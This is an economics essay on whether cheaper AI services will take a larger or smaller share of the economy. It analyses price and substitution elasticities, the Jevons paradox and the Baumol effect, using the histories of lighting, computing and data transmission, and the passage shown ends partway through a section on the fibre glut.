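# Whether cheaper AI services will take a larger or a smaller share of the economy

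## How a falling price changes what is spent on a service

When a service gets cheaper, people buy more of it, and their total spending on it can rise or fall. Economists have long asked which happens with coal, light, cloth and computers, and they now ask the same about artificial intelligence. AI models do a growing amount of cognitive labour, which means thinking, reading, writing and deciding, whether done by a person or a machine. Companies sell this work as AI services, which customers buy either as metered use or inside a product such as a translation app. The price of these services has fallen steeply, and economists disagree about how large a share of the economy they will take.

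When the price of a service falls, buyers may use so much more of it that total spending grows. *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the price of a token, the small unit of text in which sellers measure and price model use, had dropped more than 90% since 2023, yet spending on language models had doubled since late 2025. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, attributes this to companies using the savings to run more AI agents and generate more code.

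The other answer is that AI will become as cheap as light and as small a part of the economy. Turner (2025), in *AI Will Not Supercharge GDP*, imagines that by 2070 automated factories running on cheap fusion power make a drug that gives everyone a hundred years of perfect health. The drug would count for almost nothing in global GDP. As a real precedent, Turner notes that phones became thousands of times more powerful than the big computers of the 1960s, while the telecoms sector's share of GDP hardly changed.

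Both camps expect prices to fall and use to rise. They differ over how strongly use responds.

### Price elasticity and the total bill

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage rise in the quantity people buy when the price falls by one percent, written as a positive number. These percentages compound over a big price cut, so if the price falls to a tenth of its old level, the quantity grows by a factor of 10 raised to the power of the elasticity.

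| Price elasticity | Quantity after a 90% price cut | Total spending, against the old level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as much | 32% |
| 1 | 10 times as much | 100% |
| 1.5 | 32 times as much | 316% |

Buyers get more of the service in every row of the table. A lower price raises total spending if elasticity is above 1 and reduces it if elasticity is below 1. Turner's drug is an extreme case of low elasticity, since nobody needs a second course of a drug that gives perfect health. His general rule that more powerful technologies vanish faster from measured GDP therefore holds only where demand runs out in this way.

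Elasticity can change over time. When a price falls, existing customers can use more of a service, but new customers and new uses may take decades to appear. Most uses of electricity, for example, came long after lighting. An estimate over one year can therefore fall well short of the response over twenty. Elasticity falls at saturation, when buyers have most of what they want and a lower price adds little demand. Slok's figures do not establish the elasticity of demand for AI, because the models also improved over those years and more firms learned to use them. Both changes would have raised spending even at a constant price.

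Income also affects a good's expenditure share, or economic weight, which is the part of all spending, or of GDP, that goes to it. The income elasticity of demand is the percentage rise in the quantity people buy when their income rises by one percent. If a good has an income elasticity of 0.5 and its price stays constant, then when incomes double, people buy about 41% more of it and its share of their spending falls by about 29%.

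A service's share of total spending can stay constant while the quantity people buy grows rapidly. Suppose the economy grows by 2% a year, the price of a service falls by 30% a year and purchases grow by about 46% a year. After ten years people buy about 43 times as much of the service, but its share of spending is unchanged. Something similar happened with semiconductors, according to Korinek and McKelvey (2026) in *Measuring the AI Economy*. Quality-adjusted output grew enormously for decades, while the industry's share of GDP stayed modest and fairly stable.

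Their own estimate for AI in the United States has the same gap between money and quantity, although here the money is growing fast too. They estimate that AI computing added about $250 billion in value in 2025, up roughly 145% in a year and close to the revenue of the US airlines. Adjusted for quality and expressed in 2023 dollars, the same output comes to $31 trillion, about the size of the whole US economy. The $31 trillion figure does not measure what AI was worth to its users. Timothy Taylor objects in *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (Conversable Economist, 2026) that extra speed and power may matter a great deal to users up to some point and much less beyond it.

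### Jevons and the coal question

The idea that using a resource more efficiently can increase its total use goes back to William Stanley Jevons. In 1865, when many people in Britain hoped that better engines and furnaces would make the country's coal last longer, Jevons replied in *The Coal Question* that "the very contrary is the truth." He reasoned that the coal an industry burns equals the number of works times the average coal used per works. If a blast furnace needs less coal to make its iron, profits rise and draw in new capital, the price of pig iron falls, people buy more iron, and in time the additional furnaces burn more coal than the old ones saved. In Scotland the coal needed per ton of iron fell to less than a third of its former amount while total coal use rose tenfold, so iron output must have grown more than thirtyfold.

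Economists now call this the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases total use of it because demand responds strongly to the lower effective price. If the price of coal stays constant, an engine that gets ten times as much work from a ton of coal cuts the fuel cost per unit of work by 90%. Total coal use then rises only if the elasticity of demand for the engine's work exceeds 1, which is the condition in the table above.

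Jevons did not isolate the effect of price on demand, because railways, exports and a growing population would have raised the demand for iron even without more efficient furnaces. He also made an exception for household fires, which used about a third of the coal. He thought most of the coal families saved would stay unburned, since people who can heat one room with less coal do not then heat a second. When an industry did not fit his rule, he relied on the broader claim that progress in one branch of manufacture stimulates activity in the others.

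People in the AI industry use the term "Jevons paradox" more loosely. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, cited it in January 2025 when he predicted that the use of AI would skyrocket. But almost any price cut increases use, while total spending rises only if the price elasticity of demand is above 1. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) gives two conditions for the paradox to protect jobs. Demand must be sensitive to price, and human skills must be necessary complements to the tasks that machines take over.

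### AI against human work in one market

That second condition concerns the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers replace one input or good with another when their relative price changes. The two are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* uses 1/2 to represent strong complements and 5 to represent easy substitution. When the price of one good falls, demand for its complements rises and demand for its substitutes falls. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) includes both effects in the standard response to a cheaper input, along with greater use and new applications.

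Suppose customers can get a piece of work from a person or from an AI system, and would split their spending evenly if the two cost the same. Write p for the AI price relative to the human price and s for the elasticity of substitution. Then

AI's share of spending = 1 / (1 + p^(s−1))

If AI's price falls to a tenth of its starting level (p = 0.1), its share of spending rises from 50% to 91% when s = 2. When s = 0.5, its share falls to 24%, and to 9% if the price falls to a hundredth. For example, if a person has to check every machine draft, most of the money goes to the checker as drafts get cheaper.

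Narayanan and Pace (2025), in *Will Neural Scaling Laws Activate Jevons' Paradox in AI Labor Markets*, use a weighted version of this formula, in which AI would hold a share α of the market at equal prices. They conclude that no price cut can win AI the whole market while s is at or below 1. Better quality can, because it makes AI a closer replacement for a person and so raises s. In their model, s rises steadily with time, at a rate that depends on how fast computing power grows and how much each increase improves the product. Price cuts raise AI's share of the market only after s has passed 1. They add that an executive who expects falling prices to raise AI's share of revenue is in effect claiming that AI can replace human labour.

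The scenarios start with AI at a weight of 0.1% and at half the human price. In the slowest scenario, s takes 40 years to reach 1, and AI has almost no revenue at year 30 whether its price falls quickly or slowly. In the middle scenario, s reaches 1 after 13 years. AI's share of revenue is still tiny at year 10, and smaller if prices have fallen faster, but by year 30 AI has nearly all the revenue. In the fastest scenario, s reaches 1 after 4.4 years, and AI's share at year 10 is 55% if prices fall slowly and nearly 100% if they fall quickly.

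The dates deserve little trust. For the preferences that Narayanan and Pace assume, the weight term in their formula, (1−α)/α, should be raised to the power s, but they omit the exponent. Correcting this doesn't change the threshold at s = 1 or the equal-weight formula above, but it lowers the 55% to about 0.02% and the near-100% to 98%. They do acknowledge that they hold the human price fixed and that the price ratio is hard to measure when one task may take several queries and some human time.

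Narayanan and Pace treat higher education as a market with s below 1, in part because students also pay for the company of other students and for the connections they make. Open universities have sold degrees at a fraction of the usual price for decades, and the internet made distributing course material nearly free, yet Thomas Edison State University in the United States has fewer than 12,000 students.

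### Three shares that are easy to confuse

The share in that formula is AI's share of one activity. Multiplying it by the activity's share of the economy gives that activity's contribution to AI's share of the economy, and adding up the contributions of all activities gives AI's total share. People often confuse these three shares when they argue about AI.

An example with invented numbers illustrates how differently total spending on translation and spending on AI translation can change. In this example, the whole economy stays at $10,000 billion, spending on translation starts at $10 billion, with a tenth of it going to AI, and the price elasticity of demand for translation is 0.5. The price of translation then falls by 90% twice, and AI takes over all the work during the first fall.

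| | Start | After the first 90% fall | After the second 90% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share of spending on translation | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Spending on translation | $10 billion | $3.2 billion | $1 billion |
| Translation's share of the economy | 0.1% | 0.032% | 0.01% |
| AI translation's share of the economy | 0.01% | 0.032% | 0.01% |

AI ends up doing all the translation, but its share of the economy is exactly the same as at the start. With an elasticity of 1.5, the same two price falls would raise spending on translation to $100 billion and AI's share of the economy to 1%.

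Suppose AI holds a share r of spending on an activity, s is the elasticity of substitution between AI and human labor, and e is the price elasticity of demand for the activity as a whole. By a standard result in price theory, the price elasticity of demand for the AI version is then s(1−r) + e·r. While r is small, this is close to s, because AI grows mainly by taking work from people. Once r is near 1, almost no human work is left to replace, and the elasticity is close to e. With s = 3 and e = 0.5, falling prices raise AI revenue until AI has 80% of the spending, and reduce it after that. AI revenue can therefore grow rapidly at first whether it eventually ends up large or small.

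In the model of the whole economy in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), AI's share of value added rises with its productivity as long as AI is still replacing the workers it can substitute for. Each further gain in productivity raises that share by less.

### The Baumol effect

Buyers often spend the money they save on a cheap service on things that have not become cheaper. The economist William Baumol noticed in the 1960s that a string quartet still needs four players for the same length of time, while productivity elsewhere keeps rising. Danco (2025), in *Why AC is cheap, but AC repair is a luxury*, an essay on the site of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, explains that higher wages elsewhere raise the quartet's costs, because it has to pay its players enough to keep them from leaving for better-paid work. If output per hour and wages both double in manufacturing,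 and the quartet matches the raise, the labour cost of a manufactured good stays the same while the cost of a concert doubles. A household that began by spending equal sums on the two, and keeps buying them in the same proportions, now spends two thirds of that money on concerts.

The Baumol effect is the shift in the share of spending from activities whose productivity rises quickly to those whose productivity rises slowly. It occurs when people are reluctant to replace the slow-growing kind with the fast-growing kind, such as concerts with manufactured goods, so that the elasticity of substitution between the two is below 1. If people substitute readily, the share of spending shifts toward the good that is getting cheaper.

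The same thing can happen within a single job. Danco expects the part of a job that a person must still do to command a very high wage once AI has sped up the rest. Such a task is a weak link, meaning that it is hard to automate and hard to replace, so it limits the output of everything that depends on it. Weak links also matter for a takeoff, which is a rapid, AI-driven acceleration of AI capability, economic growth or both, so some models of growth under automation build on the Baumol effect.

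### Which price has fallen

All these formulas need a price, and AI has several. Token prices are the easiest to observe, but customers care about the price of a finished task. For example, a task might use $1 of tokens and $4 of a person's time for checking. If the token price falls by 90%, but a newer model reasons for longer and uses five times as many tokens, the token bill halves to 50 cents. The task then costs $4.50, only 10% less than before.

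Errors cost money too. For signing contracts or settling payments, *The Headless Firm* (2026) puts the expected cost of mistakes at orders of magnitude above the cost of computing. It treats the cost of mistakes as a permanent cost floor that better chips cannot lower, but the floor does not seem permanent, since a model that makes fewer mistakes would lower it.

A third measure is the fixed-capability price, the lowest price of a given level of AI performance, tracked over time. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that it falls by about 97% a year per token, or 94% after allowing for longer answers. Few customers see their costs drop that fast, because many keep moving to frontier models, the most capable ones available at the time. Consultants at Bain, whom Rogelberg cites, found that companies feel compelled to upgrade rather than stay with an older model and keep the savings. The US consumer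 price index for computers has the same limitation. It fell by about three quarters between 2005 and 2018, but it tracked the cost of a machine with 2005 features, which few people in 2018 would have wanted.

The p in the share formula is different again, since it is the price of AI relative to human labor. Korinek and McKelvey think this comparison will matter more as AI spreads across the economy and buyers compare its price with wages instead of with the price of last year's model. They suggest the price of AI services could then fall more slowly or even rise.

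## Lighting: a price that fell thousands of times

People in 1800 bought artificial light for the same reason they do now, to see after dark. In Britain, its price fell more than 3,000-fold over the next two centuries. For part of that time, falling prices raised the share of spending that went to light, but the share later shrank.

### Measuring light instead of lamps and fuel

Households buy candles, gas or electricity to get light, but a price index that follows the cost of electricity misses the saving when somebody invents a bulb that gives five times as much light from the same current. The Yale economist William Nordhaus avoided this problem in *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality* (1996) by pricing light in lumen-hours. A lumen is a unit of the visible light a source gives off. A candle gives about 13 lumens and a 60-watt incandescent bulb about 860. A lumen-hour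 is one lumen for one hour, and the fuel cost of light is the price of a unit of fuel divided by the lumen-hours it yields.

Nordhaus also needed efficiency figures for lamps long out of use. According to the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*, he experimented with wood fires, oil lamps (one of them Roman) and light meters. Human Progress's *Lighting costs near nothing now* reprints some of his results. A candle made of spermaceti, a wax from whales, gave 0.1 lumens per watt, an early gas lamp 0.25, an 1883 electric bulb 2.6 and a 1992 compact fluorescent bulb about 68. If energy had cost the same for both, light from the fluorescent bulb would have cost about 1/680 as much as light from the candle.

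To compare prices across very different economies, Nordhaus also expressed them in hours of work. He estimated that people in the Stone Age had to work 58 hours, mostly gathering wood, for 1,000 lumen-hours of light, which a 60-watt bulb now gives in 70 minutes. By 1800 the same amount of light took about five hours of work, and by 1992 it took less than a second. He concluded that conventional price indexes had overstated the growth in the price of light since 1800 by a factor of 900 to 1,600.

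An error of that size distorts estimates of how much light people got, but not how much they spent on it. Econlife's *The Light Side of Economic Growth* (2018) gives Nordhaus's figures for a typical middle-class urban household, which spent about 4% of its income on lamps, oil, candles and matches in 1800 and less than 1% on light in the 1990s.

### Three centuries of British demand

Fouquet and Pearson (2012), in *The Long Run Demand for Lighting*, built a yearly series for Britain. They took candle prices from the records of institutions such as Eton College and the Navy, and gas, kerosene and electricity prices from company and government statistics. They then estimated how much of each fuel went to lighting and multiplied that amount by the efficiency of the lamps in use. The early figures are rough. For example, they estimated gas use before 1881 by scaling up London's consumption to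 the whole country.

In pounds of the year 2000, the price of a million lumen-hours fell from £8,000 in 1800 to £250 in 1900 and £2.50 in 2000. Total consumption rose more than 40,000-fold. By 2000 the average person used 13 million lumen-hours a year, enough to keep a 100-watt incandescent bulb lit for about 22 hours a day. (Fouquet and Pearson put it at four hours, but that would take a bulb six times as bright as a real one.)

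Incomes were rising too, so they had to separate the effect of income from that of price. They used a vector error-correction model, a statistical method for series that drift together over long periods, and fitted it to overlapping fifty-year windows, starting with 1715 to 1765 and moving forward one year at a time to 1958 to 2008. Their elasticity for each year is the average of the estimates from all the windows that include it.

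Until the 1840s the price elasticity was about 1.2 and the income elasticity about 0.7. The price elasticity then peaked at about 1.7 in the 1860s, and the income elasticity at about 3.5 in the 1890s. Since about 1900 the price elasticity has stayed below 1, mostly between 0.4 and 0.8. The income elasticity had fallen to 1 by 1950 and to about 0.3 by 2000.

Fouquet and Pearson link the surge to the spread of new lamps. Gas reached the upper and middle classes first, because pipes were expensive to install, and kerosene brought better light to poorer households from the 1860s. They also suggest that light becomes a complement to many other things people want once people have enough of it to work, study and meet friends after dark, whereas a candle or two only helps them finish their chores.

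The direction of these changes is more reliable than the size of the peaks. For windows around 1850 to 1870, the model produced income elasticities between −2 and −10, which would mean that people used far less light as they got richer. Fouquet and Pearson could not explain these results and left them out. The peak values also fit their consumption series badly. Given the changes in price and income between 1850 and 1900, their elasticities imply that light use per person rose about 250-fold, but the series shows a rise of about 20-fold. For 1900 to 1950 the two figures are much closer, at 15-fold and 12-fold.

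A simpler comparison doesn't need the model. In the nineteenth century, light use per person rose more than 220-fold, but it would have risen less than 60-fold if both elasticities had been exactly 1. In the twentieth century, it rose only about 50-fold, compared with about 500-fold if both had been 1.

### The claim of a constant share

Tsao, Waide and Saunders (2008), in *The World's Appetite for Light*, a draft of a paper that Tsao and Waide published in 2010, reached a different conclusion. They combined seven British data points from 1700 to 2000, taken from Fouquet and Pearson's earlier work, with ten from other places between 1993 and 2006, including the United States, China and the two billion people who had no grid electricity in 1999. One equation fitted all seventeen:

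light per person = 0.0072 × GDP per person / price of light

Under this equation, people spend 0.72% of GDP on light however rich they are and whatever light costs, so the income and price elasticities of demand both equal 1. This also means more efficient lamps save no energy, because people spend the whole saving on more light.

The fit accounts for 98.6% of the variation in light use, measured on a logarithmic scale. But light use per person varies 230,000-fold across the data, so large differences in the share of spending are hard to see on that scale. Tsao and colleagues give a range of 0.39% to 1.30% for the share, a 3.3-fold difference that they call "infinitesimal" next to the range in consumption. That difference is large, though, for judging whether light's share rose or fell.

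Small departures from 1 matter for the same reason. The best-fitting elasticities were 1.08 for income and 0.90 for price, which Tsao and colleagues judged indistinguishable from 1 given the errors in the data. Yet over a 3,200-fold fall in price, a price elasticity of 0.90 leaves total spending 55% lower than an elasticity of 1 would. They also could not rule out an equation that fitted equally well, in which the share falls with income, from about 1.4% at $2,000 per person to 0.6% at $30,000.

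### Testing the constant share on Britain

In 2000 the British bought about 43,000 times as much light as in 1800, at 1/3,200 of the price, so real spending on light rose about 13-fold. Real GDP grew 35-fold according to Fouquet and Pearson's income and population figures, and 41-fold according to Tsao and colleagues' data. Because spending on light grew more slowly than GDP, its share of GDP fell to between a third and two fifths of the 1800 level. The figures in Fouquet and Pearson's earlier paper, *Seven centuries of energy services* (2006), imply a steeper drop, to about a seventh.

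Comparing only 1800 and 2000 misses what happened in between. Lighting's share of income in each year is its price times the quantity used, divided by income, and both data sets include these figures.

| Year | Price per million lumen-hours (pounds of 2000) | Light's share, from Fouquet and Pearson's data | Light's share, from Tsao and colleagues' data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 14,500 | 0.9% | 0.8% |
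| 1800 | 8,000 | 0.5% | 1.7% |
| 1850 | 2,600 | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| 1900 | 250 | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| 1950 | 18 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2000 | 2.5 | 0.2% | 0.3% |

The two columns conflict for 1800 and 1850, even though Tsao and colleagues started from an earlier version of the same British data. Nobody can therefore say with confidence in which decades the share rose. The columns agree well for the other years. The share more than doubled between 1750 and 1900, while the price fell 58-fold. The share then dropped by 85% or more over the next hundred years.

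If the income elasticity of demand for light is 1, as Tsao and colleagues assume, the price elasticity is about 1.2 for 1750 to 1900 and about 0.5 for the twentieth century. A single line fitted to both periods gives a price elasticity close to 1, which is too low for the first period and too high for the second.

### LED lamps and the present

In a 2010 presentation, *Lighting Technologies, Costs & Energy Demand*, Tsao, Saunders and colleagues described two possible futures for lighting with light-emitting diodes (LEDs). Either the 0.72% share would continue and LEDs alone would save no energy, or demand for light would become saturated and energy use would fall. In 2014 Michael Shellenberger and Ted Nordhaus argued in the *New York Times* that LEDs were unlikely to save energy. A group of energy researchers disputed this the same year in *Is there room for agreement on the merits and limits*.

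*2020 U.S. Lighting Market Characterization* (Lee, Donnelly and Phillips, 2024), prepared for the US Department of Energy, gives figures for American homes and commercial buildings.

| | 2010 | 2015 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEDs as a share of lamps | 1% | 8% | 48% |
| Lamps in use | 7.9 billion | 8.3 billion | 8.1 billion |
| Average power per lamp | 45 watts | 37 watts | 23 watts |
| Electricity for lighting (terawatt-hours) | 524 | 386 | 244 |

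Electricity use for lighting fell by more than half in ten years, and official survey figures for homes alone fell even faster. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) put home lighting at 202 billion kilowatt-hours in 2010, about 14% of home electricity, and at 81 billion in 2020, about 6%. Homes have continued switching to LEDs since then. CleanTechnica's *More U.S. Homes Used LEDs Over Other Bulb Types For Indoor Lighting* (2026) reports that 4% of households used mostly LEDs in 2015. EIA's *Lighting in U.S. homes, by home size, 2024* (2026) puts the share using LEDs for most or all of their bulbs at 63% in 2024.

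Spending on lighting these buildings fell too. At a constant 12.94 cents per kilowatt-hour, the 2024 US average given in Electrical Contractor's *EIA report shows continued shift in energy sources, rising energy prices*, the bill would have dropped from $68 billion in 2010 to $32 billion in 2020. Electricity prices rose over that decade, but by far less than the 115% needed to keep the bill level.

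These totals leave out streets, car parks and factories. If outdoor and industrial lighting still uses as much electricity as in 2015, and if lamps and fittings add a third to the cost of power (Tsao and colleagues' assumption), all US lighting costs about 0.3% of GDP. That is less than half the 0.67% they calculated for 2001, and below their range.

Americans did use some of the savings to buy more light. The U.S. Department of Energy's *A New DOE Study Characterizes the U.S. Lighting Market* reports that average efficiency rose from 36 to 51 lumens per watt between 2001 and 2015, while electricity use for lighting fell by 120 terawatt-hours to 641. Total light output therefore grew by only about a fifth. Even if better lamps caused all of that increase, and population and income none of it, the price elasticity would be about 0.5, the same as in twentieth-century Britain. Lamps per household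 rose from 43 in 2001 to 51 in 2010, but only to 52 by 2015.

So indoor demand for light in a rich country looks close to saturation, though the evidence has gaps. Lee and colleagues took household lighting hours from a 2012 study, so their estimate could not pick up households that leave efficient lamps on longer. Regulation also pushed buyers towards LEDs, and ten years may be too short for new uses of light to appear.

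Outdoor lighting may also have behaved differently. Buildings' *US DOE publishes lighting market characterization documenting SSL march* puts the previous national count at 700 terawatt-hours, which implies that the combined figure for outdoor and industrial lighting rose from about 176 terawatt-hours in 2010 to 255 in 2015. The increase could reflect more light outdoors or a more complete count.

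Tsao and colleagues saw no sign that demand for light had saturated by 2006. They considered hours of use, brightness and lit area per person separately. Hours of use are closest to a limit, because people sleep in the dark. Brightness could still rise, since a typical office has about a tenth of the light of an overcast day outdoors. Lit area per person has the most room to grow, perhaps 10-fold to 100-fold, if people light more of the space around them.

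Britain is a weaker test of how people respond to cheaper light. The Open University's *Energy in buildings* reports that electricity use for home lighting fell by about a third between 2002 and 2017, but the price of light has changed little. Our World in Data's *Light at Night* gives a price of £2.15 per million lumen-hours in 2023, compared with £2.50 in 2000, because higher electricity prices offset much of the gain from better lamps.

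Poorer countries may still be in the elastic phase. Fouquet and Pearson cite an estimate that, among poor rural households in India in the 1990s, extra use of light offset between 50% and 200% of the energy that better lamps would have saved. An offset above 100% means that total energy use rises, as Jevons expected for coal.

The history of lighting supports an early phase of elastic demand, when the share of spending rises, followed by a long decline in that share. The decline was not predictable from the price alone. Light became about 30 times cheaper in Britain in the nineteenth century and 100 times cheaper in the twentieth, but its share of spending fell by roughly 2% a year in the twentieth. Fouquet and Pearson suggest that by then the evening activities that had made people want so much more light were part of everyday life.

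## Computing and data transmission: new uses against falling prices

People use light for much the same things as they did a century ago, while the uses of computation have changed completely since the first electronic computers. The price of computation has also fallen much faster than the price of light did, yet business spending on computation is at a record share of US GDP. Sending data became far cheaper too, but the revenue of the companies that carried it grew little faster than the economy.

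### What a calculation costs

Nordhaus, who had earlier priced light in lumen-hours, did something similar for arithmetic in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007). He defined one unit of computer power as the speed of a person who, working by hand, adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds. The cost of computing is then the cost of owning and running a machine divided by the work it does, measured in those units.

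No single test suits both an adding machine and a modern computer, so Nordhaus combined several. For machines built before the Second World War, he compared speeds of addition, which was almost all that commercial machines could do. For those built from then until about 1975, he used a formula that combines calculating speed, memory and the time needed to enter data and get results. For later machines, he used benchmarks made up of real programs, including a chess player, a word processor and a simulated car crash. As a check, his colleague Ray Fair had a personal computer do 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions. The computer was 470 billion times as fast as a person, compared with 410 billion times according to the combined index.

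Between 1850 and 2006 the cost of a calculation fell by a factor of 7 trillion after inflation, and by 73 trillion relative to wages. Almost all of this came after about 1944. In 1909 the Burroughs company reported that a clerk with its adding machine worked only six times as fast as a clerk without one. As late as 1946, an abacus champion in Tokyo beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in Japan in four contests out of five. The cost then fell by about 31% a year until 1980 and 47% a year after that. (Nordhaus gives these as logarithmic rates of 37% and 64%.)

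These figures leave out software and networks, so the cost of getting something useful done with a computer probably fell by much less than the cost of a calculation.

### Spending on computers and software

Nordhaus estimates that computers, software and office equipment made up 0.1% of the US capital stock in 1945 and 2.3% in 2000. Annual spending follows a similar path. The table shows Bureau of Economic Analysis figures in billions of current dollars. The computer figures come from the *Private fixed investment* series and the software figures from the bureau's software series. The 2025 software figure is instead the bureau's total for all information technology minus the equipment in *Gross Private Domestic Investment*.

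| Year | Computers and peripherals | Software | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 1980 | 12.5 | 9.8 | 22 |
| 1990 | 39 | 45 | 84 |
| 2000 | 103 | 157 | 260 |
| 2010 | 100 | 226 | 326 |
| 2016 | 99 | 348 | 447 |
| 2024 | 179 | 693 | 872 |
| 2025 | 271 | 755 | 1,026 |

From 1960 to 2000 the total grew by about 18% a year, while US GDP in current dollars grew by 7% to 8%, so computing's share rose steeply. The share then levelled off: between 2000 and 2016 the total rose by 72% and GDP by about 80%. Businesses spent slightly less on computers in 2016 than in 2000, so hardware's share of GDP fell by nearly half, but a rise in software's share offset most of that fall.

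The share has since risen again, first because of software and then because of AI. Apricitas' *America's $1T AI Gamble* puts spending on data centres, computers and software at about 3.5% of GDP, a record. *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026) uses a narrower measure that leaves out software, and finds that the share rose from an average of about 0.7% in 2015–2022 to about 1.5% in the first quarter of 2026, with AI accounting for about 0.8 points. The AI figure may include some ordinary office equipment, because Epoch AI, which published the estimate, counts all computer spending above the earlier trend as AI spending. By the second quarter of 2026 businesses were buying computers at a rate of $406 billion a year, more than twice the 2024 level.

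Businesses have spent more on software than on computers every year since 1996, partly because software prices fell much more slowly. The software index in the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Private fixed investment, chained price index* fell only from 219 in 1959 to 100 in 2017. That index may miss many improvements in quality, but no plausible correction would bring its decline close to the fall in the cost of a calculation. Computers and software are complements, because a computer is useless without programs, so spending shifted towards the one whose price fell more slowly, which is the Baumol effect within a single industry.

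The figures cover business investment, so they leave out the phones, home computers and subscriptions that households buy. They also miss part of the move to services, because when a company rents computing from a cloud provider instead of buying servers, the table includes the provider's servers but not the rent.

### Why elasticity estimates for computers differ

Economic studies of how demand responds to computer prices measure different things. Tam (1996), in *Dynamic Price Elasticity and the Diffusion of Mainframe Computing*, examined how US organisations responded to mainframe prices from 1955 to 1984. The study used a model of how a new technology spreads, which lets the response change as more organisations adopt the machines. *Estimating Demand Elasticities in a Differentiated Product Industry* estimates elasticities for individual personal computers, treating the differences between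 models as distances in quality. Buyers who find one model too expensive can switch to a similar one, so these elasticities will be higher than the elasticity for personal computers as a whole. Brynjolfsson (1996), in *The Contribution of Information Technology to Consumer Welfare*, used the area under the demand curve to estimate what information technology is worth to consumers beyond what it costs.

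A simpler calculation gives the elasticity for the whole market and makes the main difficulty visible. From 1969 to 2004 annual investment in computers grew about 34-fold and US GDP about 12-fold, so computers' share of GDP nearly tripled. Suppose that the income elasticity was 1 and that nothing except price and income affected demand. If e is the price elasticity, then

growth in share = (factor by which the price fell)^(e−1)

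The answer depends on which price index is used. The official index for computers fell by about 17% a year relative to other prices, while Nordhaus's estimate of the cost of computer power fell by about 40% a year.

| Price index | Price fall, 1969–2004 | Implied elasticity | Effect of a further 1,000-fold price fall on the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official, computers and peripherals | 700-fold | 1.16 | 3 times as large |
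| Nordhaus, computer power | 50 million-fold | 1.06 | 1.5 times as large |

The two indexes differ because statisticians can't count computers the way Jevons counted tons of coal. A computer from 2004 is a different product from one from 1969, so they adjust the price for quality and divide spending by the adjusted price to get a quantity. Any error in the price therefore produces an equal and opposite error in the quantity. An index that exaggerates the fall in price also exaggerates the growth in quantity, which pushes the estimated elasticity towards 1.

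Official indexes are hedonic, meaning that statisticians estimate what buyers pay for features such as memory and adjust the price as those features improve. Nordhaus followed the cost of a task instead. He gives two reasons why his figures differ from the official ones. Official indexes track a computer's components, which may be a poor guide to its performance, and computers do much more than compute. In late 2005 one Dell computer was priced at $809 and its processor at $218. The rest was for drives, ports, software and assembly, whose prices probably fell more slowly. An index for whole computers should therefore fall more slowly than an index for arithmetic, and neither is simply wrong.

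### Moving along the demand curve and shifting it

Both elasticities in the table attribute to price all growth in demand that income does not explain, which probably overstates the effect of price. A demand curve shows how much people would buy at each price if everything else, including what they can do with the product, stayed the same. A lower price moves buyers along the curve. A new use shifts the curve outward, so people buy more at every price.

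For example, suppose the elasticity along the demand curve is 0.8 and the price falls by 90%. People buy 6.3 times as much and spend 37% less. If new uses raise demand by 60% over the same period, people buy about ten times as much and total spending is about the same as before. An economist who sees only the prices and quantities will estimate an elasticity of 1. But if no more uses appear, the next 90% price cut will reduce spending by 37%.

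New uses kept appearing for most of the history of computing. The first commercial machines added up ledgers. Herman Hollerith's tabulator, which counted punched cards for the 1890 US census, could not subtract or multiply. In the 1940s and 1950s scientists and armies used computers to forecast the weather, calculate the paths of shells and design atomic weapons, and large companies moved their business records onto them. Personal computers then spread computing to small firms and households, and phones spread it to people who had never owned a computer. Cloud services let new companies rent computing power instead of buying machines. Nordhaus estimates that the computer power available per hour worked in the United States rose from the equivalent of one person calculating by hand in about 1950 to a trillion times that in 2005.

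Lower prices made these uses possible, since nobody would pay 1960s prices to store family photographs, but people also had to write the software, build the networks and persuade others to change how they worked. The effects of price and of new uses are therefore hard to separate over several decades, and an elasticity estimated over fifty years includes the effect of inventions that cheap computing encouraged. It is a reliable guide to the future only if people keep inventing at the same rate.

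Flat business spending on computer hardware between 2000 and 2016 suggests that new uses do not always outweigh falling prices. As computers improved, a business could buy far more computing power for its money in 2016 than in 2000. Lower prices, higher incomes and new uses together were just enough to keep hardware spending level in dollars, so it fell as a share of GDP.

In the current boom, demand for computers has shifted outward without a price cut. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, notes that the price of computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter of 2026, after decades of falling. Investment in them still grew at a rate of 37.4%, according to Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*. If the demand curve had stayed fixed, the higher price would have reduced purchases, so the curve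 must have moved outward, and the new use that moved it was AI.

### Data transmission and the fibre glut

*The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* reports that minutes of phone calls between US states grew by about 10% a year in the 1980s and 8% a year in the late 1990s. Revenue grew far more slowly because prices were falling, and the price cuts were also the main reason people called more.

Internet traffic grew much faster than calls, though more slowly than many investors believed. James Crowe, the head of the network company Level 3, said it was doubling every three or four months, or growing 8-fold to 16-fold a year. Coffman and Odlyzko (2001), in *Growth of the Internet*, found that traffic was doubling about once a year.

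Companies built for the higher figure. Odlyzko's *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth* reports that the number of miles of long-distance fibre in the United States grew fivefold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001. Over the same period, better equipment let carriers send many colours of light down one fibre at once, which raised the capacity of each fibre about 100-fold. Potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold, while demand grew about fourfold.

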